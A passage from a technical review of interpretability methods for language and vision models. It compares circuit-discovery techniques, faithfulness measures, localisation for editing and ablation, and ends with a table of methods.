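A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without containing the components that the model normally uses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method, using human-identified circuits as a reference. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that was more faithful by KL divergence matched the reference less well. The rate was 20.6% for ACDC and highest for EAP-IG.

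Overlap with a known circuit is not a sufficient test either. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran several methods on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. Three versions of EAP fully recovered the behaviour in a patching test, but their faithfulness ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. The lowest-scoring circuit contained 67% of the known heads, compared with 60% for each of the other two. Another method filled twelve of its fifteen places with MLP blocks and found none of the known heads.

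Hanna and colleagues found a similar mismatch between tasks. Their circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming an object's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. How well a circuit works on another task depends on which components the two circuits share, as well as how many.

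The choice of test also affects which heads are found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2025 research in which tests with different replacement values and scores found different parts of the Mary-and-John circuit, and no combination found all the known heads. A defender can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring attacked and clean accuracy directly, because the aim is to change the model's answers, though these measurements do not establish how the model produced those answers.

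### Whether localisation shows where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that locating a fact in a language model gave no useful guidance on which layer was best to edit to change that fact. Hase and colleagues located each fact by disrupting the input and restoring the model's internal states at different layers, which is a form of insertion patching. They then edited the weights at each layer to replace the fact with a new one. An edit may work by overriding a fact on its way to the output, so it need not change the place where the model stores it.

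Later studies disagree about how general this is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that localisation helps if it identifies the step where the model looks up a fact. Edits to that step held up better when the question changed form, and the model was less likely to relearn the old information. However, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that well-optimised edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

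Ablation is a better test than editing because it can only remove a component's contribution, whereas an edit can add something new. Location seems to matter more for ablation, since ablating the heads that Liu and colleagues selected in CLIP worked better than ablating any of the random sets. Their weaker results in Gemma-3 show that localisation does not guarantee a better intervention, even with ablation.

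Joint ablations can locate a behaviour quite precisely. In each of the ten vision–language models Kim and colleagues studied, their regression explained on average more than 77% of the variation in the answer's score.

In the table below, one run means passing the whole chosen set of inputs through the model.

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Model runs | Treatment of interactions | Clean accuracy checked directly? |
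|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexify's search | Which heads can one ablate to weaken an attack within a budget? | Labelled clean and attacked images | Up to one per head on each image set | Tests each head with those already ablated | Yes |
| Activation patching | How much does one component matter? | Paired inputs | One per component | Tests components separately | No |
| Path patching | How much does one connection matter? | Paired inputs | One per connection | Separates direct from indirect effects | No |
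| ACDC | Which connections are enough to reproduce the output? | Paired inputs | Up to one per connection | Tests each connection after earlier deletions | No |
| EAP | Roughly how much does each connection matter? | Paired inputs | Two forward, one backward | Scores connections separately | No |
| EAP-IG | The same, allowing for larger changes | Paired inputs | About five times as many as EAP | Scores connections separately | No |
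| Learned masks | Which components reproduce the behaviour together? | Usually paired inputs | Many training steps | Adjusts all choices together | Only if the user adds a test |
| JuntaLearner | Which heads does the behaviour need? | Paired inputs | Many training steps | Patches sets of heads together | No, but its evaluation measures damage to other tasks |
| Regression on joint ablations | How much does each head contribute on average? | Inputs with a score to measure | Often thousands | Averages over many combinations | Only if the user adds a test |
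| Attribution graphs | Which features led to one answer? | One input and trained transcoders | A few after training | Traces links between features with attention fixed | No |
| Decomposition of CLIP's output | What does each head write directly to the summary? | Images | One | Leaves out effects through later components | No |
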